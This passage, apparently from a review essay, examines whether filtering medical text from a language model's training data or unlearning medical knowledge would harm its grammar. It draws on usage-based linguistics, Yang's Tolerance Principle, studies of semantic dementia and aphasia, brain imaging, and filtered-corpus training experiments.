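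If someone deleted "The nurse gave the patient insulin" from the program's corpus, the ditransitive and its link to *give* would each lose one count. Neither loss would matter much, because people give each other things in texts on every subject. Deleting "The doctor prescribed him statins" could do more damage. The ditransitive would again lose only one count, but its link to *prescribe* might disappear.

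The second premise is that the constructions people use vary with subject and situation. *Learned Construction Grammars Converge Across Registers Given Increased Exposure* (Dunn and Tayyar Madabushi, 2021) cites earlier findings that commands and *wh*-questions are much more frequent in conversation, and plain statements in formal writing. Some patterns occur almost only in medicine. Doctors write "Patient denies chest pain" without an article, and "status post appendectomy" for someone who has had an appendix out. But most sentences about medicine are ordinary English. Removing medical text therefore takes away nearly all the evidence for *status post* but only a small part of the evidence for the ditransitive.

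That follows almost from arithmetic alone. But the learner's grammar won't necessarily get worse, because the remaining text may contain more evidence than the learner needs.

### The gap between facts and grammar

The claim that words and grammar form one system does not by itself imply that removing knowledge must damage grammar. A linguist can deny that there is a boundary between lexicon and grammar and still accept one between language and knowledge. For example, someone could treat everything under formal competence, including word meanings, as one continuum and leave world knowledge outside it. On this view, a model could lose its facts about insulin and still know how to use the noun grammatically.

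Encyclopaedic semantics links factual knowledge to grammar by treating facts as part of word meaning, which helps determine which constructions a word can enter. Speakers generalise constructions from the words they find in them. In Bybee's Spanish example, *quedarse*, "to become", combines with adjectives such as *tranquilo*, *quieto* and *inmóvil*. Speakers group these adjectives by meaning and use the group to decide which new adjectives fit. An English equivalent from medicine is "They put her on insulin", where the last slot takes treatments. A learner who can't tell treatments from bones or diseases has no basis for that category. Verb agreement isn't at the same risk, because the learner only has to know whether the noun is plural.

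*Construction Grammar and Language Models* (2023) repeats Adele Goldberg's slogan that "knowledge of language is knowledge", which means that people learn language without any special apparatus for it. That can be true even if knowing about insulin is no part of knowing English, so the slogan does not predict what happens when a domain is removed.

The missing step matters less for data filtering, because a filter that deletes medical sentences removes both facts and grammatical examples. Any damage to grammar could come from the lost examples alone. To isolate the effect of lost facts, an experimenter could keep the medical text but swap its nouns at random, so that *put her on insulin* might become *put her on femurs*. The text would keep its verbs, word order and agreement. If a model trained on it did worse with *put her on* but no worse with agreement, that would give encyclopaedic semantics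 some support, and the damage would be narrow.

### Strong, graded and null predictions

The argument doesn't determine how much damage to expect. Three predictions cover the range, and comparing the model with one whose training data had the same amount of text removed at random can distinguish between them.

| Prediction | Effect of removing medicine | Expected result against the random control |
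|---|---|---|
| Strong | Grammar gets worse everywhere. | Lower accuracy on nearly every pattern, including verb agreement |
| Graded | Each pattern suffers in proportion to the evidence it loses. | Lower accuracy on patterns found mostly in medical text, little change or a slight gain elsewhere |
| Null | Grammar stays intact. | No difference on any pattern, although medical knowledge falls |

The graded row includes a slight gain because removing a domain can leave more examples of some patterns than removing the same amount of text at random. Suppose medical text makes up 20% of a corpus. Removing a random 20%, as in the control, removes about 20% of the examples of every pattern. Removing the medical text might remove 90% of the examples of *status post*, 20% of the examples of verb agreement and only 5% of the direct questions. The model without medical text is then trained on more direct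 questions than the control, so it should handle them at least as well.

An average grammar score could miss the predicted graded effect. Both models lose the same amount of text, so if one loses more evidence for some patterns, it loses less for others, and the differences roughly cancel in the average. A proper test would sort patterns by the share of their examples that came from medical text and check whether accuracy falls as that share rises. BLiMP could not test *status post* this way because it has no set of sentences for it.

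Developers would like the null prediction to be true. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) goes further and aims to separate linguistic competence from factual knowledge altogether. It concedes that metaphors, cultural references and specialist terms often depend on both in ways that are hard to separate. Those are mostly problems of understanding, so a model could have all of them and still write grammatically.

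Neither a null nor a graded result would settle the dispute between linguists. A separate grammar would produce a null result, but so would a usage-based learner with plenty of evidence left. A graded result would fit usage-based theory well, but it would also fit almost any theory in which learners need examples. Only the strong prediction, if it came true, would be hard to explain without an unusually tight connection between a subject and the whole of grammar.

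### How much grammar belongs to one register?

Usage-based theory itself gives a reason to doubt the strong prediction. Most constructions occur in texts on many subjects, so the remaining text still contains examples of them. *Exposure and Emergence in Usage-Based Grammar* (Dunn, 2022) measured how far this holds for different registers in 35 languages. Dunn ran a grammar-learning program separately on tweets, Wikipedia articles and general web pages, increasing the amount of text from 100,000 to two million words.

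The program labels each word with the word itself, its part of speech and a group of words with similar meanings. It then looks for sequences in which one label helps to predict the next, and keeps the set of these sequences that gives the shortest combined description of the grammar and the text. One resulting construction is *due* followed by a preposition, an article or similar word, and a noun, as in "due to the fact".

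Dunn compared two grammars by dividing the number of constructions they share by the number found in either. If each grammar has 100 constructions and they share 67, the overlap is about 0.50. That was the overlap between English grammars learned from Wikipedia and from web pages at two million words. When he gave more weight to constructions frequent in a separate collection of subtitles, news and Bible translations, the overlap rose to 0.69. He concluded that registers differ mainly in their rarer constructions.

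Registers also become more alike as the amount of text grows. In the earlier study by Dunn and Tayyar Madabushi, the overlap between registers in six Germanic languages rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 as the text grew from 100,000 words to two million. The core of frequent constructions settled early in most languages. A learner can therefore get much of the common grammar from one register, which favours the graded prediction over the strong one. This suggests that a learner who saw no medical text would still acquire the ditransitive but might not acquire *status post*.

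Dunn also measured how fast vocabularies and grammars grow with the amount of text, and these results are less reassuring. He fitted the formula V = kW^α, where W is the number of words in the text, V is the number of different words or constructions learned, and k is a constant. The average α was 0.64 for vocabulary and 0.99 for grammar, so doubling the text multiplies the vocabulary by about 1.56 but nearly doubles the number of constructions. The first 100,000 words, a twentieth of the text, contained 16.3% of the final vocabulary but only 4.5% of the final grammar.

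If the same curves hold when text shrinks, a learner with 80% of the text would have 13% fewer words and 20% fewer constructions. Grammar, measured by the number of constructions, would then be more sensitive to lost text than vocabulary. But most of the missing constructions would presumably be rare, and many of the program's constructions are close variants of each other. The curves stop at two million words, less than half of what Charles Yang, a linguist who studies how children learn rules, assumes is said to a child in a year. Language models train on far more, and nobody knows whether the number of constructions keeps growing at the same rate.

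Dunn found no significant correlation between how fast a language's vocabulary grows and how fast its grammar does. If grammar simply followed vocabulary, he argues, the two rates should be correlated. This counts a little against the strong prediction, but Dunn compared different languages, such as Finnish and Urdu. Bates and Goodman found a close link between vocabulary and grammar among children learning the same language, so the two findings can both be right.

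The overlap figures are only a rough guide to the effect of removing a subject. Wikipedia and Twitter are registers rather than subjects, and people discuss medicine in both. Dunn also gave every grammar the same ready-made groups of similar words, whereas a model without medical text must form its categories from the remaining text. Some of the differences may also be noise, since the program can produce somewhat different grammars from similar text. The figures vary widely by language too, with an overlap for frequent constructions of 0.80 in Urdu but 0.37 in Thai.

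Medical writing is also one kind of formal scientific prose. If a filter removed 20% of a corpus and that 20% contained half of all the scientific writing, patterns typical of scientific papers in general would lose about half their evidence, even though they aren't specific to medicine. The graded prediction therefore depends on both how much text is removed and what remaining text resembles it.

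### A rule that fails when thirty verbs go

Grammar may not decline gradually as the evidence for it is removed. Yang has proposed a formula for when a rule fails. He is not a usage-based linguist. He titled his overview of the field *A Formalist Perspective on Language Acquisition* (2018), and he answered Goldberg's summary of her theory with "I have no idea what this means." But he agrees with Bybee that a rule's productivity depends on how many different words follow it, so his formula can show how removing words might affect a rule.

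Yang, in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, assumes that speakers check a word against the known exceptions, most frequent first, before they apply a rule. This is quick when there are few exceptions, but when there are many, it is faster to memorise every word and have no rule. The calculation assumes that the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. If a learner knows N words, searching the full list then takes N/H_N steps on average, where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. A rule with e exceptions takes (e/N)(e/H_e) + (1 − e/N)e steps. The first term is the time for the exceptions, and the second is the time for regular words, which the speaker reaches only after checking every exception. The two options take about equally long when e is N/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, so a rule is productive if it has no more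 exceptions than that.

Suppose a learner knows 120 verbs and 24 of them are irregular. The limit on irregular verbs is 120/ln 120, or about 25, so the learner just barely keeps the rule.

| Text the learner sees | Verbs | Exceptions | Limit | Does the rule survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 120 | 24 | 25.1 | Yes |
| 30 regular domain verbs removed | 90 | 24 | 20.0 | No |
| 30 verbs removed, exceptions in proportion | 90 | 18 | 20.0 | Yes |

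The last two learners know the same number of verbs, but only one has the rule. The middle row is probably more like removing medicine, and the bottom row more like removing random text. Irregular English verbs tend to be everyday words such as *go* and *take*, which appear in all kinds of text, while technical verbs such as *intubate* and *catheterise* form the past tense with *-ed*.

The example works because the rule starts so close to its limit, and the real past tense is further from its own. In a five-million-word collection of speech to children, Yang counts 1,022 verbs in the past tense, of which 127 are irregular. The limit is about 147 irregular verbs. A filter would have to remove some 165 regular verbs, and no irregular ones, before the rule failed, and parents don't use that many medical verbs with toddlers. Yang also thinks that children settle a rule after at most a few hundred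 words, so technical verbs learned later would not affect it.

Removing words can also damage grammar by making a pattern too productive. Among the 40 most common English verbs that can describe causing someone to have something, Yang finds 30 that occur in the ditransitive and 10 that don't. The limit is just under 11 exceptions, so a child should generalise the pattern, and children do say things like "I delivered you pizzas". With the top 50 verbs, 16 don't occur in it and the limit is 13, so learners should stop generalising and memorise which verbs allow it. If a filter removed enough of the rarer verbs that don't allow it, a learner might go on saying "She donated the museum a painting".

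A rule that fails when all verbs are counted together may still work for some of them. In German, no plural ending covers enough nouns to pass Yang's test. He argues that children divide the nouns by gender and final sound and find endings that pass within the smaller groups. In *A User's Defense of the Tolerance Principle*, Yang (2023) stresses that frequency always works together with other parts of the grammar. The learner in the middle row might likewise keep a past-tense rule for a smaller group of verbs.

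There is decent evidence for Yang's threshold in young children. In a 2023 experiment by Rushen Shi and Emeryse Emond, 14-month-olds heard 16 sentences, most of which changed their word order in the same way. The infants generalised the change when there were five exceptions but not when there were six. The formula allows 5.77 exceptions for 16 sentences, which is consistent with both results.

In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) found that a small language model behaved differently. They trained many copies of BabyBERTa, a model designed to learn from about as much language as a child hears. Each training sentence had three nonsense words followed by the same words in a new order. Most sentences used one order, ABC–BAC, and the exceptions used another. The test used new words and measured whether the models preferred the main order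 to one they had never seen. Accuracy fell gradually as exceptions increased, with no significant drop at Yang's limit, and some models did well far beyond it. A second experiment, with strings of zeros and ones, showed the same gradual decline.

In the middle row of the table, exceptions would rise from 20% of the verbs to 27%, and the accuracy of a model like this would fall somewhat rather than collapse. BabyBERTa is tiny and the sentences were nonsense, so larger models might behave differently, but the result fits a prediction of gradual decline better than one of sudden failure.

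Repetition also helped the models, contrary to Yang's principle. Friedman and colleagues report that training ten times on 4,000 sentences gave about the same accuracy as training four times on 10,000. A developer might therefore make up for some of the lost medical text by repeating the remaining text. That could restore evidence for verb agreement, but it would not help a model learn *status post*, which hardly occurs in the remaining text.

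### Never learned, or learned and then lost

A learner who loses medicine later has already built its language patterns with the help of the medical text, while one who never saw that text has to build them from what remains. If Yang is right that children settle on a rule early, the difference could be large. A child who settles on the past-tense rule with 120 verbs and then forgets 30 regular ones should keep the rule, but a child who only ever meets the other 90 should never form it. Early settling is Yang's conjecture, though, and BabyBERTa learns gradually and shows no sign of it.

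Usage-based linguists expect something similar for a different reason. Bybee holds that memories strengthen with repetition and fade without it. Someone who stops reading about medicine still hears verbs agree with their subjects all day, so only the patterns specific to medicine should fade.

Dunn simulated this kind of forgetting by merging the grammars from the three registers and exposing the result to new text in blocks of 100,000 words, taking the registers in turn. Each construction started with a weight of 1, lost 0.25 whenever a block didn't contain it, and returned to 1 whenever a block did. Five misses in a row removed it. The grammars shrank quickly over the first 500,000 or 600,000 words and more slowly after that, but the most common constructions remained throughout. The simulation shows that common grammar survives if people or models forget this way, but it can't show that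 they do, because Dunn chose the rate of forgetting himself.

A pattern can even last longer than the uses that gave rise to it. In Shakespeare, "are going to see the queen's picture" describes people on their way to see it. Speakers used *be going to* so often that it came to express intention and then the future, as in "It's going to rain," which involves no travel. Bybee explains that frequent use made the phrase independent of the construction it came from. This change took many generations, but the same reasoning suggests that a well-practised pattern doesn't need continued support from its original examples.

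Unlearning, however, differs from forgetting through disuse because it changes the model's parameters directly. In Langacker's picture of a neural network, the same connections hold both the examples and the pattern. A change meant to suppress "The nurses were giving the patient insulin" could therefore weaken verb agreement too, even if most of the evidence for agreement came from other domains. How far the damage spreads would depend on the procedure as well as the text. Training on a retain set at the same time would supply fresh examples of agreement, but few or none of *status post*.

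## Do people who lose knowledge also lose grammar?

Adults who lose knowledge to certain brain diseases mostly keep their grammar, although it changes in small ways. These diseases are the nearest human equivalent to unlearning, because they remove knowledge decades after the patients learned to speak. The patients' grammar therefore seems to need little continued support from what they know.

### Losing concepts and keeping sentences

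In semantic dementia, the front parts of the temporal lobes shrink, usually more on the left, and patients gradually lose their concepts. They forget what words mean and what things are. *The Relation Between Content and Structure in Language Production* (Meteyard and Patterson, 2009) describes patients who, when they redraw a picture from memory, give a duck four legs or leave out a camel's hump. Some no longer know how to use a corkscrew. Yet patients remember events in their own lives fairly well and talk fluently.

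*Primary progressive aphasia* (Marshall, Hardy and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of what such patients say and write. One patient, eleven years into the illness, said of a drawing of a kitchen, "Cookie jar, I don't understand that quite either what they're doing." Another wrote, after nine years, "I am sorry that I have no brain now." That sentence has a subordinate clause and correct verb forms. A patient with a related disease, which affects grammar first, wrote "I have do pushed the door" after only two years.

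*Semantic dementia Brazilian study of nineteen cases* (Senaha, Caramelli and colleagues, 2007) reports that all 19 patients did better on sentences than on single words. They understood 89.2% of sentences and 72.4% of single words, and could name about 10 of 60 drawings on average. The median sentence score was 97.4%, and seven patients made no mistakes. The patient with the lowest sentence score understood only 10% of the single words and kept asking what words like "pushes" and "pulls" meant, which the patient had to know to work out who was pushing whom.

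When someone loses the meaning of a word, it can look as if they have lost grammar. *Verbal and non-verbal semantic impairment* (2007), by Senaha, Caramelli and colleagues, describes a retired biology teacher with the same disease who understood all 38 spoken sentences in one test but only 13 of 17 words. On the hardest part of another test, which required her to follow instructions, she scored 14 out of 21, but she scored 19 when the researchers replaced the verb "touch" with "lean".

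The way semantic dementia is diagnosed creates a selection effect. The criteria that John Hodges and colleagues proposed in 1992 include relatively spared syntax, so a patient who lost concepts and grammar together would probably receive a different diagnosis. The cases therefore show that people can lose a great deal of knowledge and keep most of their grammar, but not how often this happens. Many sentence tests are also easy, so they may miss mild problems with grammar.

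*Sentence Comprehension in Primary Progressive Aphasia* (Carthery-Goulart, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2022) used a harder test, TROG2-Br, the Brazilian version of the Test for Reception of Grammar. It covers 20 constructions with four items each. The person hears a sentence such as "The sheep the girl looks at is running" and chooses the matching picture out of four. One mistake on a construction suggests a lapse of attention, while three or four suggest that the person can't interpret it. The "semantic" group in the table has what other researchers call semantic dementia, and the remaining patients have other progressive language disorders.

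| Group | People | Average score out of 80 | Share of errors suggesting a real grammatical deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 74 | 73.6 | 5% |
| Semantic | 12 | 60.3 | 31% |
| Logopenic (trouble finding words and repeating sentences) | 5 | 52.2 | 40% |
| Agrammatic or non-fluent | 6 | 50.0 | 45% |
| Mixed | 11 | 46.7 | 55% |

The semantic group scored 13 points below the healthy group despite having twice as much schooling, and healthy people with more schooling tended to score higher. So the semantic group's comprehension of grammar was not normal, even though the test uses everyday words. They did better than the other patients, but with such small groups the difference was not statistically significant. Scores within the semantic group ranged from 36 to 79. Half of its members had shrinkage or reduced activity outside the temporal lobes, which might explain some of the low scores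 but can't be the whole explanation, because one of the best performers had shrinkage throughout the brain.

### Irregular verbs and vague words

Patients with semantic dementia also provide evidence in the dispute between Steven Pinker and researchers who think a single mechanism produces the past tense of both regular and irregular verbs. In *Deficits in irregular past-tense verb morphology associated with degraded semantic knowledge*, Patterson, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2001) tested 11 patients on both kinds. The patients were close to normal on regular verbs and invented ones. They did much worse on irregular verbs, especially the less common ones, and those who had lost more of the verbs' meanings made more mistakes.

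Pinker's theory explains this easily, since the disease would damage the memory for irregular forms and leave the rule for regular ones intact. Some patients with other kinds of brain damage have the opposite problem. Michael Ullman and colleagues tested one who produced 69% of irregular past tenses correctly but only 20% of regular ones. The obvious explanation seems to be that regular and irregular forms depend on separate mechanisms, and that either can fail without the other.

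But Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg built a single neural network, with units for the sounds and meanings of verbs, and produced both patterns by damaging different parts of it. Patterson and colleagues explain why damage to meaning affects irregular verbs most. Since most English verbs take *-ed*, the network tends to add it to everything. Very common verbs such as *go* are exceptions because the network has been trained on them so often. For rarer irregular verbs such as *grind*, the network relies more on the verb's meaning, and when damage weakens that input, it adds *-ed* instead. Two abilities can therefore fail separately even though one mechanism produces both, so a damaged language model that loses one ability and keeps another may not have a separate mechanism for each.

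Losing knowledge seems to affect language differently from having trouble reaching it. *"Pre-semantic" cognition revisited* (2009) compared semantic dementia with semantic aphasia, in which patients still have their concepts but can't control their access to them. The patients with semantic aphasia made fewer errors in which a regular pattern replaces an exception, such as adding *-ed* to an irregular verb. Similarly, a model may lack medical knowledge, or have it but refuse to use it.

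The changes are harder to spot in ordinary conversation. Meteyard and Patterson counted the errors in interviews where eight patients and eight healthy people talked about their lives. The patients often replaced specific nouns and verbs with vague ones such as *thing* and *place*, as earlier studies had found. They also produced more wrong grammatical words, wrong complex word forms and malformed sentences than the healthy speakers, though most of the errors were subtle. They rarely left grammatical words out. In *Ever decreasing circles* (2014), Meteyard, Quain and Patterson found that patients also used a narrower range of complex verb forms.

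Meteyard and Patterson think that grammatical words also depend on meaning, though less than nouns and verbs do. In one of their examples, a speaker choosing between *clean up* and *clean out* needs a stable idea of what is happening to a cupboard. Such combinations are partly vocabulary and partly grammar. Langacker would expect the damage to affect them before it affects word order.

These losses fit the graded prediction only in part. Rare and specific items go first, and patterns that speakers use in every conversation survive. But semantic dementia doesn't remove knowledge of just one subject, so it can't test whether patterns typical of a lost subject suffer most. The grammatical changes may also not occur in everyone. *Structurally well formed narrative production* (Kavé, Leonard and colleagues, 2007) reports on a woman whose syntax and word forms stayed essentially unaffected over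 three years while her vocabulary kept shrinking.

The past-tense results also differ from the worked example based on Charles Yang's formula, in which a learner who never encountered 30 regular verbs failed to form the *-ed* rule. Patients with semantic dementia have lost the meanings of many verbs that once supported the rule, but they still use it, if anything too often. Once speakers have learned a general pattern, they no longer seem to need all the words they learned it from.

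### Losing animals but not tools

A few people lose one category of knowledge and keep the rest, which is the closest human parallel to removing a domain. In 1984, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described patients recovering from a brain infection. One of them, known as JBR, could identify about 90% of the objects in a set of pictures but only 6% of the living things. He could explain what a briefcase was for, but when they asked him about a parrot, he said he didn't know. A year later, John Hart, Rita Berndt and Alfonso Caramazza described a patient who could name an abacus and a sphinx but had trouble with a peach and an orange.

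Bates and Goodman mention similar deficits for colours, body parts and household objects, and list several rival explanations. One is that the brain has a separate module for each category. Another is that people know animals mainly by how they look and tools mainly by how they use them, so damage to visual knowledge harms knowledge of animals more. A third is based on how features cluster within a category.

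A simulation by Shtyrov, Efremov and colleagues (2023), in *Breakdown of category-specific word representations in a brain-constrained neurocomputational model*, lends some support to the second explanation. They trained a model of twelve brain areas on words for objects, which they linked to vision, and words for actions, which they linked to movement. They predicted that damage to the area that shrinks in semantic dementia would affect object words more, because that area belongs to the visual pathway. The damage had this effect even though nothing in the model marked objects as a category.

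If this is right, JBR lost one kind of information rather than knowledge of one subject. In 1998, Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton argued instead that evolution gave people dedicated systems for animals and plants. Neither account gives a reason to expect a separate place in the brain for medicine, which mixes visual knowledge, procedures, chemistry and much else.

Marshall and colleagues have noticed that semantic dementia may first affect a specialised vocabulary the person once mastered, such as the names of flowers for a gardener or Greek playwrights for a classicist. The biology teacher who understood all 38 sentences is a good example, although she had also lost many words for household items. She could list only seven living things, while women with a similar education listed about 50, and she couldn't think of a single breed of dog.

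JBR and the biology teacher both lost knowledge they once had. In 2003, Martha Farah and Carol Rabinowitz described a boy who was closer to a filtered model, because his brain was damaged when he was a day old, before he could learn about living things. At 16, he still knew far less about them than about objects. Research on such cases has concentrated on naming and knowledge, so it offers little detailed evidence about grammar. A small loss of the kind that Meteyard and Patterson found could easily have gone unnoticed.

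### Do words and grammar break down together?

Aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, most often follows a stroke. From the 1970s, many researchers took it as evidence that grammar and vocabulary are separate modules. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and drop grammatical words. They understand "The apple was eaten by the girl", because apples don't eat, but often fail on "The boy was pushed by the girl", where only the grammar shows who pushed whom. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. One of them said of his stroke that "all the feffort had gone with it". On the modular view, people with Broca's aphasia have lost grammar and people with Wernicke's aphasia have lost meaning. Yosef Grodzinsky makes the narrower claim that Broca's area handles sentences where a phrase has moved from its usual position, such as passives.

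Bates and Goodman reject this reading because all known forms of aphasia include trouble finding words, so nobody seems to lose grammar alone. They also find that patients make similar errors with vocabulary and grammar. Patients who leave out grammatical words tend to leave out nouns and verbs as well, while those who use the wrong noun also use wrong endings. Wrong endings are easy to miss in English because it has so few, but German and Italian patients with Wernicke's aphasia make many such errors. Patients with Broca's aphasia can often still detect grammatical mistakes in other people's speech, which suggests that they still have their grammar but have trouble using it.

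In *Language Deficits, Localization, and Grammar* (2001), Dick, Bates and colleagues compared 56 people with aphasia with 216 students, most of whom had to listen under difficult conditions. Everyone heard sentences about one animal attacking another and pressed a button to indicate the attacker. Two types of sentence put the attacker first ("The dog is biting the cow" and "It's the dog that is biting the cow"). The other two put the victim first ("The cow is bitten by the dog" and "It's the cow that the dog is biting").

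Most groups of patients had more trouble when the victim came first, and the location of the damage made no significant difference. Only seven patients met Grodzinsky's strict definition of a grammatical deficit, and three of those had Broca's aphasia. The healthy students made the same kinds of mistake when the researchers sped up the speech, muffled it or added noise, but remembering six digits at the same time had no effect. Dick and colleagues attribute the difficulty to uncommon word order. "It's the dog that is biting the cow" is a rare type of sentence, but its subject, verb and object come in the same order as in most English sentences, so listeners have had plenty of practice with that order.

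This is strong evidence against a grammar module in Broca's area. It also complicates the search for side effects of removing knowledge from language models. Background noise impairs a student's handling of unusual sentence patterns first, even though it removes no knowledge. So if a model does worse on rare constructions after a developer removes medical knowledge, the cause could be slight general damage rather than a special connection between those constructions and medical text.

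The evidence that words and grammar break down together is weaker for dementia. Bates and Goodman cite a study in which Alzheimer's patients, asked what had happened to a goat in a film, rarely used the passive and gave answers like "He was just sitting there and the horse bit him." Bates and Goodman see this as the grammatical equivalent of saying *thing* for a forgotten noun. But *Dependency Grammar Approach to the Syntactic Complexity* describes continuing disagreement over how much syntax Alzheimer's patients lose, and *Beyond Individual Features* cites an analysis in which problems with meaning and with syntax were less closely correlated in people with dementia than in healthy people.

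A single system of words and grammar could produce even the contrast seen in semantic dementia, where patients who can name only a sixth of a set of drawings may understand nearly every sentence. Patients keep very common words such as *thing* and *go*, and the main sentence patterns of a language are more common than almost any noun. If the disease spares whatever speakers have practised most, it will spare most of the grammar, whether or not the brain stores grammar separately.

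### One network for language, other systems for knowledge

Brain imaging is a more direct way to look for the boundaries. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, and her colleagues scan people with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. They locate each person's language network by finding the areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. These areas lie mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. In a 2020 paper, *Lack of selectivity for syntax relative to word meanings throughout the language network*, they looked for a part of the network that specialises in grammar. In one experiment, people read sentences with either a grammatical error or a word that made no sense. Across three experiments, no area responded more strongly to syntax than to word meaning, and some responded more strongly to word meaning.

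The same network has little to do with many other kinds of thinking. In 2011 Fedorenko, Michael Behr and Nancy Kanwisher found that it hardly responded to mental arithmetic, memory tasks or music. A study of patients supports this too. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe aphasia who could no longer tell apart sentences like "The boy chased the girl" and "The girl chased the boy", but could still solve sums in which the order of the numbers mattered.

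The evidence on world knowledge is less clear-cut. In a 2021 study, Anna Ivanova, Fedorenko and colleagues showed people pictures of likely and unlikely events. The language network responded when people judged which was which, though less than it did to sentences. However, two people who had lost nearly all their language made the same judgements almost as well as healthy people. So the network takes part in thinking about events, but people can make these judgements without it. Mahowald, Fedorenko and colleagues rely partly on such findings to distinguish formal from functional competence.

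Together, these results suggest that words and grammar can form one system, as usage-based linguists think, while much of what people know about the world lies outside it. That fits less well with encyclopaedic semantics, which counts such knowledge as part of word meaning. At first, the biology teacher could match related pictures perfectly but made mistakes when she saw the same items as words, so Senaha and colleagues concluded that knowledge of words and knowledge of things are at least partly separate. Fourteen months later, though, she had begun to fail with pictures too, and wondered whether a drawing of asparagus was an animal. In many other patients, both kinds of knowledge decline together.

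Other neuroscientists doubt that words and grammar share the whole network. Christophe Pallier, Anne-Dominique Devauchelle and Stanislas Dehaene reported in 2011 that some frontal and temporal areas responded more as phrases got longer, even when nonsense replaced the nouns and verbs, while other areas did so only with real words. William Matchin and Gregory Hickok likewise assign different syntactic functions to different areas. Cory Shain, Fedorenko and colleagues revisited Pallier's finding in 2024, locating the network separately in each person, and found sensitivity to both structure and meaning throughout it. That weakens the case for separate areas, but functional MRI averages over many thousands of neurons at each point, so it could fail to distinguish neighboring groups of cells with different functions.

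### From patients to models

A filtered model is more like someone who never studied medicine than like these patients. Most people never study it, and they speak their language well. But they have heard decades of ordinary talk about colds, broken legs and a neighbour's operation, and a strict filter may remove such talk from the training data too.

Unlearning resembles brain disease, but the damage spreads differently. Disease follows the anatomy of the brain, so it can destroy the front of the temporal lobes while much of the language network still works. An unlearning procedure changes whichever parameters reduce its training loss, wherever they are. The human evidence doesn't guarantee that language models develop a comparable division between language and knowledge.

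Shtyrov and colleagues point out further differences between brains and typical artificial networks. Researchers still dispute whether the brain learns from anything like the error signal that trains these networks. Connections in the brain are also sparse and mostly local, whereas these networks connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. A change in one place may therefore have wider effects in a model than in a brain.

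Semantic dementia also develops over years, during which patients hear and produce thousands of ordinary sentences a day. This practice may help maintain common grammatical patterns. During unlearning, a model gets comparable practice only from the retain set.

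## Which training text does a model's grammar depend on?

A language model's grasp of a grammatical pattern seems to depend mainly on sentences with similar structures, whatever those sentences are about. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers delete chosen sentences from a training corpus, train a new model on the rest and test its grammar. The experiments described here removed examples of grammatical patterns, or sentences that help a model learn those patterns. None removed a whole subject such as medicine, so any conclusion about the effect of doing so is an inference.

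### How much text grammar needs

The simplest experiment is to vary the amount of training text. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020), Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues tested twelve models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books, along with RoBERTa, a leading model of the time trained on about 30 billion words. On BLiMP, which pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, scores improved most between 1 million and 100 million words. The models trained on 100 million words came within 9 points of human accuracy, and RoBERTa scored only 6 points higher than they did.

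Models needed more text to learn some grammatical patterns than others. Training on more than 10 million words hardly improved their handling of agreement, as in "these casseroles disgust Kayla". Zhang and colleagues think this is because agreement occurs in most sentences and the agreeing words are usually close together. Models kept getting better at questions such as "What did the nurse say the patient wanted?", where *what* belongs with a distant verb, up to about 100 million words. Even 30 billion words weren't enough for them to learn some rules about quantifiers, such as the one that allows "Nobody ate more than two cookies" but not "Nobody ate at least two cookies".

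Models needed far more text to learn common sense. In one test, a model must work out what *it* refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". Scores rose noticeably only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. On a broader set of language-understanding tasks, most scores were still rising at 30 billion words.

Zhang and colleagues tested common sense rather than recall of facts, but learning facts also seems to take much more text than learning grammar. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained a model on 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. It scored 98.1% on one set of BLiMP pairs but only 3.6% on a test of 7,731 facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of. A similar model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia scored 13.4% on the fact test. That test is much harder to pass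 by luck, because the model has to rank the right answer above about 30 others in three differently worded sentences, but the gap between the grammar and fact scores is very large even allowing for this.

A larger corpus doesn't guarantee better grammar. In *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (2021), Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner gave the same twelve models a different set of grammar tests. One model trained on 100 million words outscored all three trained on a billion, and scored 15 points higher than another trained on 100 million. Since models trained on equal amounts of text can differ this much, a drop of a few points after removing text is weak evidence of harm unless it recurs over several training runs.

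A developer who filters medical text out of a modern training corpus still has far more than 100 million words left, so a shortage of text should not harm the model's grammar. But the samples Zhang and colleagues used contained a little of everything, so their results can't show what happens when one kind of sentence is missing.

### Removing every example of a pattern

In filtered-corpus training, researchers remove every sentence that contains a chosen pattern from the training text, train a new model on the rest, and test it on that pattern. The removed sentences are the direct evidence for the pattern, and any remaining text that helps the model learn it is indirect evidence. In 2024, Abhinav Patil, Jaap Jumelet and colleagues did this for 15 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP. Their study is a chapter of Jumelet's thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models*.

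One test sentence is "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", where the verb has to agree with *sketch* and not with the nearer noun *lights*. The filter removed every sentence whose subject contained a phrase like *of lights*, which amounted to 18.5% of the corpus. The remaining text still included sentences like "The sketch doesn't appear" and "She bought a sketch of lights". To pass the test, the model had to combine what it learned from both kinds of sentence.

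Patil and colleagues trained 160 models on English Wikipedia, half of them transformers, the design behind current language models, and half LSTMs, an older design. When filters removed the direct evidence for a grammatical pattern from the training text, accuracy on that pattern fell by an average of 4.6 points for transformers and 5.4 for LSTMs. The transformers still scored 68.8% on these patterns, where guessing gives 50%.

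The damage had little to do with how much text the filter removed. One filter removed 18.5% of the sentences and lowered transformers' scores by 7.9 points on examples like "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". Another filter removed sentences in which words like *any* or *ever* follow *only*, as in "Only Bill would ever complain". These made up just 0.09% of the sentences, but removing them lowered transformers' scores on that pattern by 29.3 points.

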